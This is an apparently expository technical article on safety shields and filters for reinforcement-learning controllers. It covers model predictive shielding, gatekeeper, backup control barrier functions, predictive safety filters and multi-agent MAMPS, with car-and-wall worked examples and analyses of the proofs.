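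Bastani took the recursive argument from model predictive safety certification, which Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed. Their method uses an optimiser to search for the escape path at every step. They had focused mainly on linear systems, where this search is fast. Bastani's shield simulates a fixed backup policy instead of searching, so it can also handle nonlinear systems with modest computation.

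A short recovery horizon does not weaken the guarantee. It can make the shield reject a state from which the backup could recover, but it cannot make the shield accept an unrecoverable one. In effect, a short horizon limits the car's speed. If the shield examined only eight states, a car starting from rest could never exceed 17.5 m/s.

The time limit that Bastani allows on the check works the same way. When it expires, the backup acts. This is safe whatever the unfinished simulation would have found, because the current state is already recoverable. If every check timed out, the backup would stay in control, and the car would stop and remain parked. However, the backup's own action has to be ready in time, and a complicated backup policy may take too long to compute it.

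*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* treats the choice of horizon N as a trade-off between computing time, which grows roughly in proportion to N, and how restrictive the shield is. Beyond a certain point, a longer horizon made no significant difference to the shield.

### Starting from an unrecoverable state

If x(0) is not recoverable, the induction cannot begin, and the theorem guarantees nothing. For example, the car at 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall crashes with or without a shield.

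From other unrecoverable starts, the car can still stop in time, but a shield can cause a crash. For example, the car is again travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the wall, and the shield uses the gentle backup from the previous section, which brakes at 2.5 m/s². The learned policy brakes as hard as it can and, left alone, would stop the car in time. But after one step of hard braking, the car would be doing 17.5 m/s at 40.6 metres from the wall, and the gentle backup would need 61 metres to stop it from there. The shield therefore replaces hard braking with gentle braking at this and every later step, and the car hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

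When Bastani's shield rejects an action, the action may have been bad or the situation may already have been lost. A second simulation, starting from x instead of x', would distinguish the two. If the system started in a recoverable state and all the premises hold, this simulation always succeeds, so a failure would mean that some premise is false, perhaps because the brakes are weaker than in the model. The printed algorithm has no such test, but adding one would take only about as much computation as the check the shield already runs.

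Running that simulation once before the learned policy takes over is also the most direct way to establish that the initial state is recoverable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) makes a check of this kind an explicit condition of its theorem, requiring the safety monitor to classify the fallback policy as safe from the initial state.

Designers can often avoid the question by starting the system inside T, for example with a car parked or a walking robot upright. If a car is already on the road, its driver can keep control until the planner has verified a fail-safe trajectory.

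In training, an experimenter can also end or restart the run when the state is outside the certified set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) does this. It assumes a certified set at the outset and applies its shield only inside that set. Restarting is easy in a simulator, but a real car moving at 20 m/s can't be reset.

A disturbance can also push a running system into a state from which the shield finds no safe plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism for this case and for bad initial states. When no plan satisfies every constraint, the mechanism permits violations and chooses a plan that keeps them small. This is meant to make the system converge back to states where the ordinary shield works. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) builds on this mechanism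 because initial states in practice may not satisfy the constraints.

Convergence is a weaker guarantee than safety, since the system may break its constraints on the way back. That is good enough for a room that has become two degrees too warm, but not for a car that might hit a wall.

### A terminal set that is safe but not invariant

When the system is already in T, the refused case of the proof relies on T being invariant. Bastani's stated assumption is slightly weaker. It requires the backup policy to keep the system safe when it starts from any state in T, but not to keep it in T. Bastani then treats it as clear that the backup always moves the system from one recoverable state to another, which can be false under this assumption.

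For a counterexample, let the backup be full braking again, and let T contain the states in which the car is doing exactly 5 m/s with more than 2.5 metres to the wall. The car can stop from any of these states, so the backup is safe forever from T, as the assumption requires. But after one step of braking, the car is doing 2.5 m/s and has left T. Braking will never bring it back to 5 m/s, so by the definition its new state is unrecoverable. The induction fails at this step, although the car is in no danger.

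The theorem is still true, but proving it takes a different induction. Let B be the set of states from which the backup policy would be safe forever if it took over and kept control. The new induction shows that the system never leaves B.

- The start is in B by assumption.
- If the shield accepts an action, the backup can take the next state safely to T, and it is safe forever from T. The next state is therefore in B.
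- If the shield refuses, the system takes one step along a path that is safe forever. The rest of that path is also safe forever, so the next state is in B too.

Every state in B is safe, so the system is always safe. The proof tracks a different property, but the algorithm is unchanged.

The new proof also covers more starting states. Suppose the backup would need 500 steps to bring x(0) to T, and the shield simulates only 100. Then x(0) is not in R(100), but it is in B, so the system is safe forever. The shield may block many actions until the backup has brought the system closer to T.

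This argument requires the backup's action to depend only on the state. If the backup stores other values, the state must include them. For example, the backup in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* stores a target, a reference trajectory and a count of the steps it has taken.

Later papers have mostly avoided the problem by assuming more. Kim and colleagues define a backup policy so that the terminal set is invariant, and Banerjee and colleagues assume in their proof that the backup keeps the system within the recoverable states. The theorem in *Human-AI Safety* is closer to the repaired proof. Its monitor checks whether the fallback would still maintain safety after the proposed action, and the statement of the theorem includes no terminal set. This makes the theorem very general, and it is meant to cover chatbots as well as robots.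 But it requires a monitor that can correctly judge whether the fallback would maintain safety forever. Bastani's shield can do this because its terminal set lets it check with a finite simulation.

The same idea extends to requirements that depend on the system's history. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) writes these requirements as logical formulas about whole runs. It counts a partial run as failed if no future actions could satisfy the formula. Its filter overrides an action only when it would make the formula impossible to satisfy.

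The guarantee requires the backup to be safe forever from T, and no change to the proof can remove this requirement. Suppose a designer treats hovering as a terminal state for a drone and leaves the battery charge out of the model. The shield may then let the drone fly until it has too little charge to reach a landing place, because every simulation along the way would end in a hover and pass.

### Where the proof uses the other premises

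The remaining premises are deterministic dynamics, an accurate model, correct observations and timely action. The proof uses all of them when it treats a simulated state as the real one. If the dynamics are random, x' is only one of the states that might come next, and the others may be unrecoverable. If the model is wrong, the car may not stop where the simulated car did. If an observation is wrong, the simulation starts in a state the car is not in. If an action is late, the car drives uncontrolled for a period that the simulation left out. The backup relies on these premises as much as the learned policy does, because the only evidence that the backup will work is an earlier simulation.

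The simulation can also miss what happens between its steps. Hsu and colleagues warn that anyone using a discrete-time model should ensure the system is safe then too. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 metres in half a second. If the shield checked only the state at the end of each step, the simulated car could pass through a cyclist crossing the road. The wall does not cause this problem, because it spans the road and the gap between it and the car never grows, so a car that is short of the wall at the end of a step was short of it throughout.

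### The cart-pole experiment

Bastani tested the rule in 2019 in the cart-pole runs described earlier, in which policies trained on 200 steps had to control the system for 1,000. Only the shielded policy kept its safety score of 100 percent. The recovery policy was a network of the same size as the learned policy. Each training run began with all four state variables within 0.05 of balance. The shield's recovery horizon was 100, so it simulated up to 100 states before every action.

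Over 200 steps, the unshielded policy moved the cart further than the shielded one. Over 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy still moved the cart well but did not keep the pole within its limit.

The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the dynamics were known and deterministic. Safety could have failed only through two known weak points in the terminal set, the polynomial approximation and the choice of the nearest equilibrium, and it did not fail in these runs.

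*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* includes a more recent comparison on a cart-pole task with the same target speed. It leaves out the noise and disturbances for Bastani's method, which cannot handle them. Over five training runs, Bastani's method was safe every time and had an average return of 43. Constrained policy optimisation, a form of constrained reinforcement learning, returned 152 with a safety probability of 0.98. A second constrained method returned 171 with a safety probability of only 0.81.

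## How often a shield intervenes, and what freer shields must prove

Two shields can give the same guarantee but differ greatly in how much they let the learned policy do. Kim and colleagues compare shields, which control engineers call "safety filters", by their filter-inactive sets. A shield's filter-inactive set contains the states where it carries out the learned policy's action unchanged. The larger the set, the more permissive the shield.

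The set depends on the learned policy as well as the shield. In the car-and-wall example, with full braking as the backup and half-second steps, a policy that holds speed v covers v/2 metres in one step and then needs v²/10 metres to stop. Model predictive shielding therefore allows the policy to act only if the gap is more than v/2 + v²/10, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s. In recoverable states, it never overrides a policy that always brakes fully.

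A larger set does not ensure fewer interventions over a whole run, because different shields lead the machine into different states. Kim and colleagues therefore also measure the fraction of time that the shield allows the learned policy's action.

### A crossing the car never crosses

Suppose the road ahead has a 20-metre level crossing instead of a wall. The car may drive over the crossing but must not stop on it. The terminal set contains the states in which the car is at rest off the crossing.

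The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from the crossing. If it holds its speed for one step and then brakes, it stops after 50 metres, on the crossing. Model predictive shielding therefore blocks that step, and the car stops just short of the crossing, although driving straight over would have been safe.

More training cannot solve this. If the car's top speed is 20 m/s and it accelerates no harder than it brakes, the point where it could stop moves forward by less than 20 metres in half a second. That point can never pass from one side of the crossing to the other in a single step, so the shield keeps the car on the near side whatever policy it learns.

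Kim and colleagues trace unnecessary interventions to what they call "safety evaluation on backup". The shield tests whether the backup policy could take over almost immediately, so it rejects a safe action if that particular backup could not take over after it. In their motorway simulation, a car's own lane is clear, another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the lane beyond that is empty. The backup policy is to change to the empty lane. Model predictive shielding triggers this lane change even though going straight is safe.

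### gatekeeper and the time of the switch

A shield called gatekeeper tests more than one plan, each of which follows the learned policy up to some switching time and the backup policy after that. Model predictive shielding tests only the plan that switches after one step. At the level crossing, gatekeeper also tests a plan that holds speed for a second and a half before braking. The car would cover 30 metres, brake over the next 40, and stop 5 metres past the crossing, so the plan passes the test.

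Half a second later, the car is 35 metres from the crossing. If the backup took over now, the car would stop on the tracks, so it is no longer in a recoverable state as defined earlier. The induction for model predictive shielding does not cover this case, so gatekeeper needs a different one. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that the machine always has a committed plan that is safe forever. If a new plan passes the check, it replaces the committed one; otherwise the machine keeps following the plan it has. That plan cannot run out, because it ends in the terminal set, where the backup policy can keep the machine indefinitely.

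The drawback of this freedom is that gatekeeper may rely on several seconds of the learned policy's actions, whereas model predictive shielding relies only on the single action it has just checked. If a training update changed the policy while the car was on its way to the crossing, the car would have to carry out the stored actions and ignore the new policy's. The version that Kim and colleagues describe stores only the switching time and keeps calling the policy, which is sound if the policy is a fixed function of the state.

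Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much worse a plan can be than the best safe plan. Suppose a plan gets a one-point penalty for every second it departs from the learned policy's course. A plan that follows that course for six of the next ten seconds has a total penalty of at most 4 points. No plan's penalty can be below zero, so this plan is at most 4 points worse than the best safe plan. Under other scoring rules, the latest switch does not always have the lowest penalty. Agrawal and Panagou pick the switch with the lowest penalty, while Kim and colleagues pick the latest.

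### Backup control barrier functions

Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper either keep the learned policy's action or replace it, while a backup control barrier function adjusts it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a braking problem equivalent to the car and the wall.

A barrier function h measures the margin of safety and is negative in states the system must avoid. The gap d alone will not do. Its rate of change does not depend on the acceleration, and a car that is touching the wall and still moving cannot be saved. The right choice is the distance left over after full braking, h = d − v²/10. The filter requires that

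dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

For the car, let α(h) = κh for some constant κ, and let a be the acceleration. Then dh/dt = −v − va/5, and the condition becomes

a ≤ −5 + 5κh/v

The filter chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the one the learned policy proposed. With κ = 1 per second, a car doing 20 m/s at 52 metres from the wall has a margin of 12 metres and must brake at 2 m/s² or more. Model predictive shielding would still let it hold its speed there. The barrier filter starts to intervene at 60 metres, earlier but more gently than model predictive shielding, which starts at 50 metres. With κ = 4, the barrier filter starts at 45 metres, so neither method is always more permissive.

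Most systems have no such formula for h, so the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. It sets h to the smallest margin along the simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. It also computes how a small change in the current action would shift each point on the path. This gives one linear condition on the action for each point, and a quadratic program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, finds the nearest action that meets them all. In practice the program includes only finitely many points.

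The program always has a solution because the backup policy's action always satisfies its constraints. If the machine follows the backup, it moves along the simulated path, so the points ahead stay where they were and their margins do not shrink. For the car, full braking makes dh/dt zero. The path also gains a new point at its far end, which is certain to be safe only because the terminal set is invariant. Chen and colleagues also assume that α suits the terminal set.

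The method needs differentiable dynamics in which the action enters linearly. It also has the same weakness at the level crossing. In continuous time the car's stopping point moves smoothly, so it would have to lie on the crossing for a while before moving past it, which the filter does not allow.

### Predictive safety filters

In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use an optimiser instead of a fixed backup policy to plan a path to the terminal set. At every step, the optimiser searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps the system within its constraints and ends in the terminal set, with the first action as close as possible to the learned policy's. The system takes that first action, and the optimiser plans again from the new state.

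In the earlier gentle-backup example, a shield replaced hard braking with soft braking and drove the car into the wall. A predictive filter would find the hard-braking plan and allow it. It would also get the car over the level crossing if its plans can be at least 11 half-second steps long.

Whenever model predictive shielding accepts an action, a predictive filter with a long enough horizon should accept it too, since the action followed by the backup's actions is one of the plans the filter could choose. This assumes the optimiser finds that plan. Schoellig and colleagues note that the search is a quadratic program for linear dynamics with flat-sided constraint sets. For nonlinear dynamics, the search is nonconvex, and a solver can miss a plan that exists.

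If the terminal set is invariant, a valid plan yields a valid plan for the next step. The new plan drops the first action, which the machine has just carried out, and adds one action of the terminal controller at the end. It again has N steps and ends in the terminal set.

Wabersich and Zeilinger assume less. Like Bastani's backup policy, their terminal controller may leave the terminal set as long as it keeps the system safe. A full-length plan may therefore not exist even if one existed a step earlier, and their algorithm allows for this. Suppose N is 5 and the optimiser last found a full plan at step 10. If it finds none at step 11, it looks for a four-step plan, which must exist because the rest of the old plan is one. If it still finds no full plan at step 12, it looks for a three-step plan, and so on until step 15, when the system is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes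 over. This reasoning assumes an exact model. With an inexact one, the rest of the old plan may no longer work, and according to *Predictive control barrier functions*, even minor deviations can make such a filter fail.

### What the inclusion results say

Kim and colleagues prove two results about the filter-inactive sets. One is that gatekeeper leaves the learned policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does. This follows because switching after one step is among the plans that gatekeeper tests.

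The other concerns backup control barrier functions. Suppose the barrier filter does nothing at a given state or at any nearby recoverable state. The learned policy can then run for at least a short time without leaving the recoverable set, and switching to the backup policy at the end of that time is safe, so gatekeeper also accepts the state. The argument fails on the edge of the barrier filter's inactive set, where the time available may be zero.

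This second result assumes that gatekeeper can switch after any length of time, however short. The working program tries only switching times that are multiples of its update interval. With κ = 4, the barrier filter lets the car hold 20 m/s at 47 metres from the wall. A gatekeeper that can switch only every half second does not allow this, because after half a second the gap would be 37 metres and the car needs 40.

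In the robot and disc simulation described earlier, gatekeeper accepts a visibly larger region than the other two shields. The robot can accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s² along each axis, so if it switches to the backup's line on the other side of the disc while the disc is still ahead, it may hit the disc. The switch is harmless once the robot has passed the disc, and gatekeeper finds this later switch.

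Kim and colleagues also ran the three shields in the hallway with the sweeping obstacle and on the motorway. Each figure is an average over five trials.

| Task | Shield | Steps with action unchanged | Reached goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms |
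| Motorway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms |

In the hallway, the first two shields sent the robot back to the side pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and the robot never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once, then went on. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time to 1.30 ms, so a freer shield need not be slow. With a short search horizon or a coarse grid of switching times, however, gatekeeper behaves almost exactly like model predictive shielding.

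### Shields without a terminal set

A terminal set is hard to construct when a robot discovers its surroundings as it moves. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) therefore simulate a library of fallback policies and require only that one of them stay safe for a few seconds. They state that this does not establish safety for all time. To recover the permanent guarantee, they restrict the library to true backup policies with valid barrier functions and assume that the dynamics and constraints stay fixed, so the policy chosen at one step remains available at the next.

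The policy library method was tested on a simulated hospital robot in 100 cases. Stretchers as wide as the corridor approached at 3 m/s, and the robot's top speed was 2.85 m/s, so it could neither pass nor outrun them and had to enter a room. The robot reached its goal in 86 percent of cases with the policy library, 14 percent with gatekeeper, 4 percent with model predictive shielding and none with a backup barrier function. The comparison favors the library, because the other three methods had a single backup that retraced the robot's route, while the library included entering nearby rooms. It does show that a guarantee gives little protection once events have made the backup invalid. The library method has no permanent guarantee here either, and 12 percent of its runs ended in a collision or with no permitted action left.

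A variant with the same library chose the fallback policy that required the smallest change to the proposed action, and it succeeded in only 1 percent of cases. The successful version chose the policy that left the widest range of actions open. Intervening as little as possible now can leave the robot with no way out later, so a low rate of intervention is a doubtful goal in itself.

### Better replacements for refused actions

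A shield can also keep its test and improve on what it does after a refusal. In dynamic model predictive shielding, Banerjee and colleagues let a planner choose the replacement, with the backup policy in reserve. They measure the harm done by a poor replacement as recovery regret:

RR = E[ I(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b(s))) ]

The average is over the states s that the shielded system visits, with earlier visits counting for more. I(s) is 1 if the shield hands control to the backup in state s and 0 otherwise. V\*(s) is the highest return obtainable from s, and Q\*(s, b(s)) is the return from taking the backup's action b(s) first and the best possible actions afterwards. If the backup acts in a tenth of the visited states and lowers the highest obtainable return by 3 points each time, the recovery regret is 0.3.

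The planner looks n steps ahead. For each candidate path, it adds up the rewards along the path and the learned policy's estimate of the return from the end of it, so the search takes some account of rewards beyond those n steps. During training, the learned policy receives a large penalty for each refused action and also learns from the planner's replacements.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the recovery regret is at most of order γⁿ, where n is the horizon and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This bound shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows, but slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the five-step horizon in their experiments reduces the bound by only 5 percent.

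In 2024 they tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. On those eight, their results table shows that the shield intervened an average of 21 times per episode, compared with 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. This matches the 76 percent reduction they report, though their text gives the averages as 24.7 and 124.1. They also report 29 percent higher returns. In their table, returns over all 13 tasks average 21.3 for the new method and 15.1 for the older one, a gain of about 41 percent. The 29 percent appears to be how far the older method's returns fell below the new method's.

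The difference was greatest in a task where the agent had to pass through openings in two thick, rotating walls. The ordinary backup pushed the agent back out each time, and most runs never got beyond the first wall. In many of the tasks, the ordinary shield intervened more often as training went on, because the policy learned to head straight for the goal and the shield kept blocking it. The planner took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code and needed an exact, deterministic model.

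*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to grids. The agent has a table of the expected return of every action in every cell. The shield deliberately intervenes before it has to, by checking whether the agent's intended course is safe for the next N steps. If it isn't, the program copies the part of the table that covers nearby cells and updates the copy by simulated practice, in which a basic shield corrects every unsafe move. The agent then acts on the updated copy.

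In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. A basic shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" left the agent permanently stuck. With N = 0 the agent moved in a loop, and with N = 1 it found a route that was on average 6 percent longer than the best one. In another test, a gate on the route opened at the third step, and the basic shield did slightly better because waiting happened to be the right move.

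Jin and colleagues argue that the updated table converges to the best safe behaviour if the model is complete, the surroundings do not change and N is large enough to cover every reachable cell. Moving obstacles make this much harder, because an obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of the largest grid they used.

### The cost in reward

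*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the long run, a sufficiently permissive shield does not reduce the reward a policy can earn, though many researchers believe that any shield must. The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the viability kernel K, the largest set of states from which some controller can stay safe forever.

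The filter lets only safe actions through, so no filtered policy can achieve a higher return than the best safe policy. The filter never changes safe actions, so the best safe policy keeps its full return. The highest return with the filter therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy. A learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment, so an algorithm that would find the best policy in any ordinary environment will also find the best policy with the filter in place.

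The premises are that every run starts in K, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists and stays on after training. The learning algorithm must also converge, which is not guaranteed for most deep reinforcement learning. The comparison is only with other safe policies, so an unsafe policy may still earn more reward.

A shield with a fixed backup is usually not perfect, but much of the argument still applies. Model predictive shielding accepts every action that leads to a recoverable state and replaces any other action with one that does. The same two steps show that the best return under this shield equals the best return of any policy that stays among the recoverable states. The agent loses access to whatever lies outside those states, which at the level crossing is everything on the far side.

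This also helps explain the result with the rotating walls. Banerjee and colleagues' planner passes only through recoverable states, so the ordinary shield would have accepted the same actions if the learned policy had proposed them. The ordinary version was held back because its policy never learned to propose them. Oh and colleagues' theorem describes where learning ends up if it converges, but doesn't guarantee how long that takes.

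Oh and colleagues tested their claim on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. In one, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it had to drive fast round a circle without crossing the wall. One of their two filters simulated a fallback policy until the robot came to rest, much like model predictive shielding, and the other used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. They compared both with an unfiltered learner whose run ended at the first violation, and with constrained policy optimisation.

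The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs on either task. The neural filter had some, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. On the goal task, both filtered policies earned about as much reward as the unfiltered learner, and constrained policy optimisation reached the same level only with much longer training. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

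These results are evidence against the idea that shielding always reduces reward, but they are a weak test of the theorem. Neither filter was perfect, since the neural one made mistakes and the simulating one depended on its fallback. The obstacles also stood still, and a robot that can stop almost anywhere loses little reward when it is required to always be able to stop. In the cart-pole comparison described earlier, where stopping is hard, Bastani's shield earned less than a third as much reward as constrained policy optimisation, which was not perfectly safe. Some of that difference may be due to requiring perfect safety, and some to the particular backup used. The experiment does not show how much each contributed, because nobody computed what the best perfectly safe policy would have earned.

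## Many agents under one central shield

Two cars drive towards each other on a single-track road. They are 60 metres apart, each is doing 20 m/s, and each can brake at 5 m/s², so each needs 40 metres to stop. If either car treats the other as parked, it calculates that it has 20 metres to spare. But both cars are moving, so together they need 80 metres. Even if both brake fully straight away, they collide after two seconds, each still doing 10 m/s.

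### Recoverability belongs to the team

With several robots, recoverability is a property of the joint state, which lists the state of every robot and the positions of the obstacles. One robot's own state may not show that a crash is coming, so the shield has to simulate all the backup policies together. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate robots jointly in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* because two robots may each brake within their physical limits and still come too close before they stop.

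Comparing the robots' stopping points is not enough either, because two robots whose paths cross may collide at the crossing even if their stopping points are far apart and well beyond it.

A group of robots can also be unsafe even when every pair in it is safe. A robot with one neighbour closing in from the left and another from the right may be able to dodge either one but not both. Control theorists call such states a "leaky corner". In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) compute for each pair the states from which some manoeuvre keeps the two apart. A joint state can belong to every pair's set and still force the team into a violation. They describe it as an open problem to find these states without redoing the whole computation for the full team.

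With a fixed backup policy, checking robots in pairs is enough to protect the whole team if each robot's backup depends only on its own state, as full braking does. Each robot then follows the same path whichever neighbour the shield compares it with, so if no pair collides in the simulation, no robots collide. The drawback is a smaller recoverable set, because it excludes states from which the team could avoid a collision only by swerving.

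### The team as one large robot

The simplest way to shield a team is to treat it as one large robot. Its state is the joint state, its action is the list of all the robots' actions, and its backup policy is all the robots' backups running at once. The single-robot proof then applies unchanged.

A central shield of this kind can check combinations of actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The pair (1, 0) gives the team the highest reward, and a central shield allows it. If each agent were instead limited to actions that are safe whatever the other does, both would have to choose 0.

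The check is also practical to compute. For N robots, the shield simulates N braking paths and compares N(N − 1)/2 pairs at each step, so the work grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Computing a central shield in advance is far harder. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) did this for agents on small grid maps, but could not compute a central shield for more than two agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625, and the number of joint positions grows in the same way.

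The large robot has only one backup policy, so when one robot's proposal makes the check fail, every robot brakes. Suppose each of 20 robots independently proposes an unsafe action in 5 percent of steps. All 20 proposals are safe in only 36 percent of steps, so the shield brakes the whole team in the other 64 percent, usually because of just one or two robots.

The team can even freeze permanently. This can happen when all the robots are at rest and one of them, almost touching an obstacle, proposes to drive into it. The shield rejects the move, and all the robots stay where they are. Since the joint state hasn't changed, a deterministic learned policy proposes the same move at the next step, and the shield rejects it again.

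### How MAMPS chooses who brakes

*MAMPS*, short for multi-agent model predictive shielding (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019), lets some robots brake while others carry on. At each step, the algorithm searches for a way to assign each robot either its learned policy or its backup policy so that the next joint state is recoverable.

1. Put every robot on its learned policy.
2. Compute the joint state that the current assignment would produce after one step.
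3. From that state, simulate the whole team on its backup policies, and record for each robot whether it recovers.
4. If every robot recovers, send out the actions. (The printed pseudocode returns the next state here instead of the actions, which must be a slip.)
5. Otherwise, move each robot that failed to its backup policy. It stays there for the rest of the search.
6. If step 5 moved nobody, because the robots that failed were already on their backups, move the whole team to its backups.
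7. Go back to step 2.

An assignment lasts for one step. At the next one, the search begins again with every robot on its learned policy.

The simulation in step 3 keeps two flags for each robot. The "safe" flag starts true and turns false permanently the first time the robot is in an unsafe state. The "recovered" flag starts false and turns true permanently if the robot reaches its own terminal set while its safe flag is still true. For robots that brake to a halt, recovering means stopping without having hit anything. The simulation runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the recovered flags.

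Zhang and colleagues illustrate the search with a picture of three robots. The middle robot is heading for an obstacle. If it brakes, the right-hand robot will run into it unless that robot brakes too. The left-hand robot can carry on.

The numbers from the car example fit this picture. Steps last half a second, and every robot does 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². The middle robot is 45 metres from the obstacle, the right-hand robot is 6 metres behind it in the same lane, and the left-hand robot has a clear road. Each learned policy proposes to hold speed. (To keep things simple, a simulated robot that hits something drives on.)

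| Round | Left | Middle | Right | Who fails, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | learned | learned | learned | Middle: it has 35 m left after the step and needs 40 m |
| 2 | learned | backup | learned | Middle and right: the right-hand robot travels 50 m in all, the middle one 40 m, and the gap is 6 m |
| 3 | learned | backup | backup | nobody |

In the third round, both braking robots travel 40 metres. The middle one stops 5 metres short of the obstacle and the other stays 6 metres behind it. A shield that treated the team as one large robot would have braked all three.

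### Greedy search and its mistakes

There are 2^N ways to assign N robots to two policies. Zhang and colleagues define the best assignment as the one that leaves the most robots on their learned policies. An exhaustive search would find it, but MAMPS uses a greedy search instead. Each unsuccessful round takes at least one more robot off its learned policy, so MAMPS tests at most N + 1 assignments.

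| Robots | Possible assignments | Most that MAMPS tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 31 |

With 20 robots and a simulation of 120 states, one test compares 22,800 pairs of positions. The greedy search makes fewer than half a million comparisons at worst, while a search through every assignment could need 24 billion.

An exact search doesn't always have to test every assignment, though. A program could try them in order of how many robots are on backup, starting with none, and stop at the first assignment that passes. If two of 20 robots have to brake, it tests at most 211 assignments. The exact search becomes impractical only when many robots have to brake at once, which happens in crowds.

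Greedy search can also stop more robots than necessary, because it moves the robots that fail, which are not always the ones causing the problem. Suppose a heavy truck is crossing a warehouse, and a small robot waits just outside its path. The small robot's learned policy proposes to edge forward into the path.

In the simulation, the small robot stops almost at once and counts as recovered. The truck can't stop in time and hits it, so the truck fails and MAMPS switches it to its backup policy. In the second round, the truck brakes one step earlier but still hits the small robot. The truck is already on its backup, so neither one switches policy. With the search stuck, step 6 puts both on their backups. This is safe, but the truck brakes unnecessarily, since keeping the small robot where it was would have been enough.

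ElSayed-Aly and colleagues precompute a shield that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it achieves this minimum exactly. It can also substitute any safe action, whereas MAMPS can substitute only the backup's. However, this requires exponential computation, which limited them to two agents.

### The proof, and a loop that may never end

The theorem guarantees that a team starting in its terminal set stays safe forever under MAMPS. Starting in any recoverable state is enough, as it is with one robot.

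Half of the proof is immediate. MAMPS sends out actions only after simulating the state they lead to and finding it recoverable, so the team stays in recoverable states as long as MAMPS always sends out actions.

The other half of the proof is showing that the search ends. If no earlier assignment passes, the search reaches the one in which every robot uses its backup. By the single-robot proof, one backup step from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, so this assignment passes and MAMPS sends out its actions.

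If the team is already in the terminal set, however, that proof needs the set to be invariant. Zhang and colleagues, like Bastani, assume only that a team starting in the set stays safe under the backup policy. This weaker assumption did not endanger the robot when there was only one, but in MAMPS it can prevent the program from ever producing an action.

In the earlier counterexample, the terminal set contains the states where a single car is moving at exactly 5 m/s with room to brake before the wall. Suppose the car is 4 metres from the wall and its learned policy proposes holding that speed for another half-second step. The car would then be 1.5 metres from the wall, too close to stop in time, so the check fails.

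MAMPS then tests the backup. One step of braking would leave the car doing 2.5 m/s, about 2.1 metres from the wall. As before, the car would be in no danger but would have left the terminal set permanently, so the check fails again. The algorithm switches the car to its backup, which it is already on, and repeats the test forever, so no command reaches the brakes. Bastani's shield, by contrast, carries out the backup's action without checking it, and the car stops 1.5 metres short of the wall.

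Requiring an invariant terminal set closes the gap. Zhang and colleagues' example meets this requirement because its terminal set contains teams at rest and the backup policy keeps them at rest. Kim, Zhang and colleagues build the requirement into their check by making the simulation at least one step longer than the longest stop, so that nothing is moving in its last state.

A programmer could also follow Bastani and send out the backup actions unchecked once the search has only those left. The program would then always finish after at most N checks. The team would also stay safe forever, by the repaired single-robot induction, provided the check never accepts a joint state from which the backups would fail.

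### A robot that comes to harm after it has parked

That proviso can fail, because MAMPS defines recoverability separately for each robot. A state is recoverable for one robot if that robot stays safe until it reaches its own terminal set, and recoverable for the team if it is recoverable for every robot. MAMPS says it is easy to see that the whole team then stays safe until it reaches the team's terminal set. But the robots may reach their terminal sets at different times, and the definition ignores what happens to a robot after it reaches its own.

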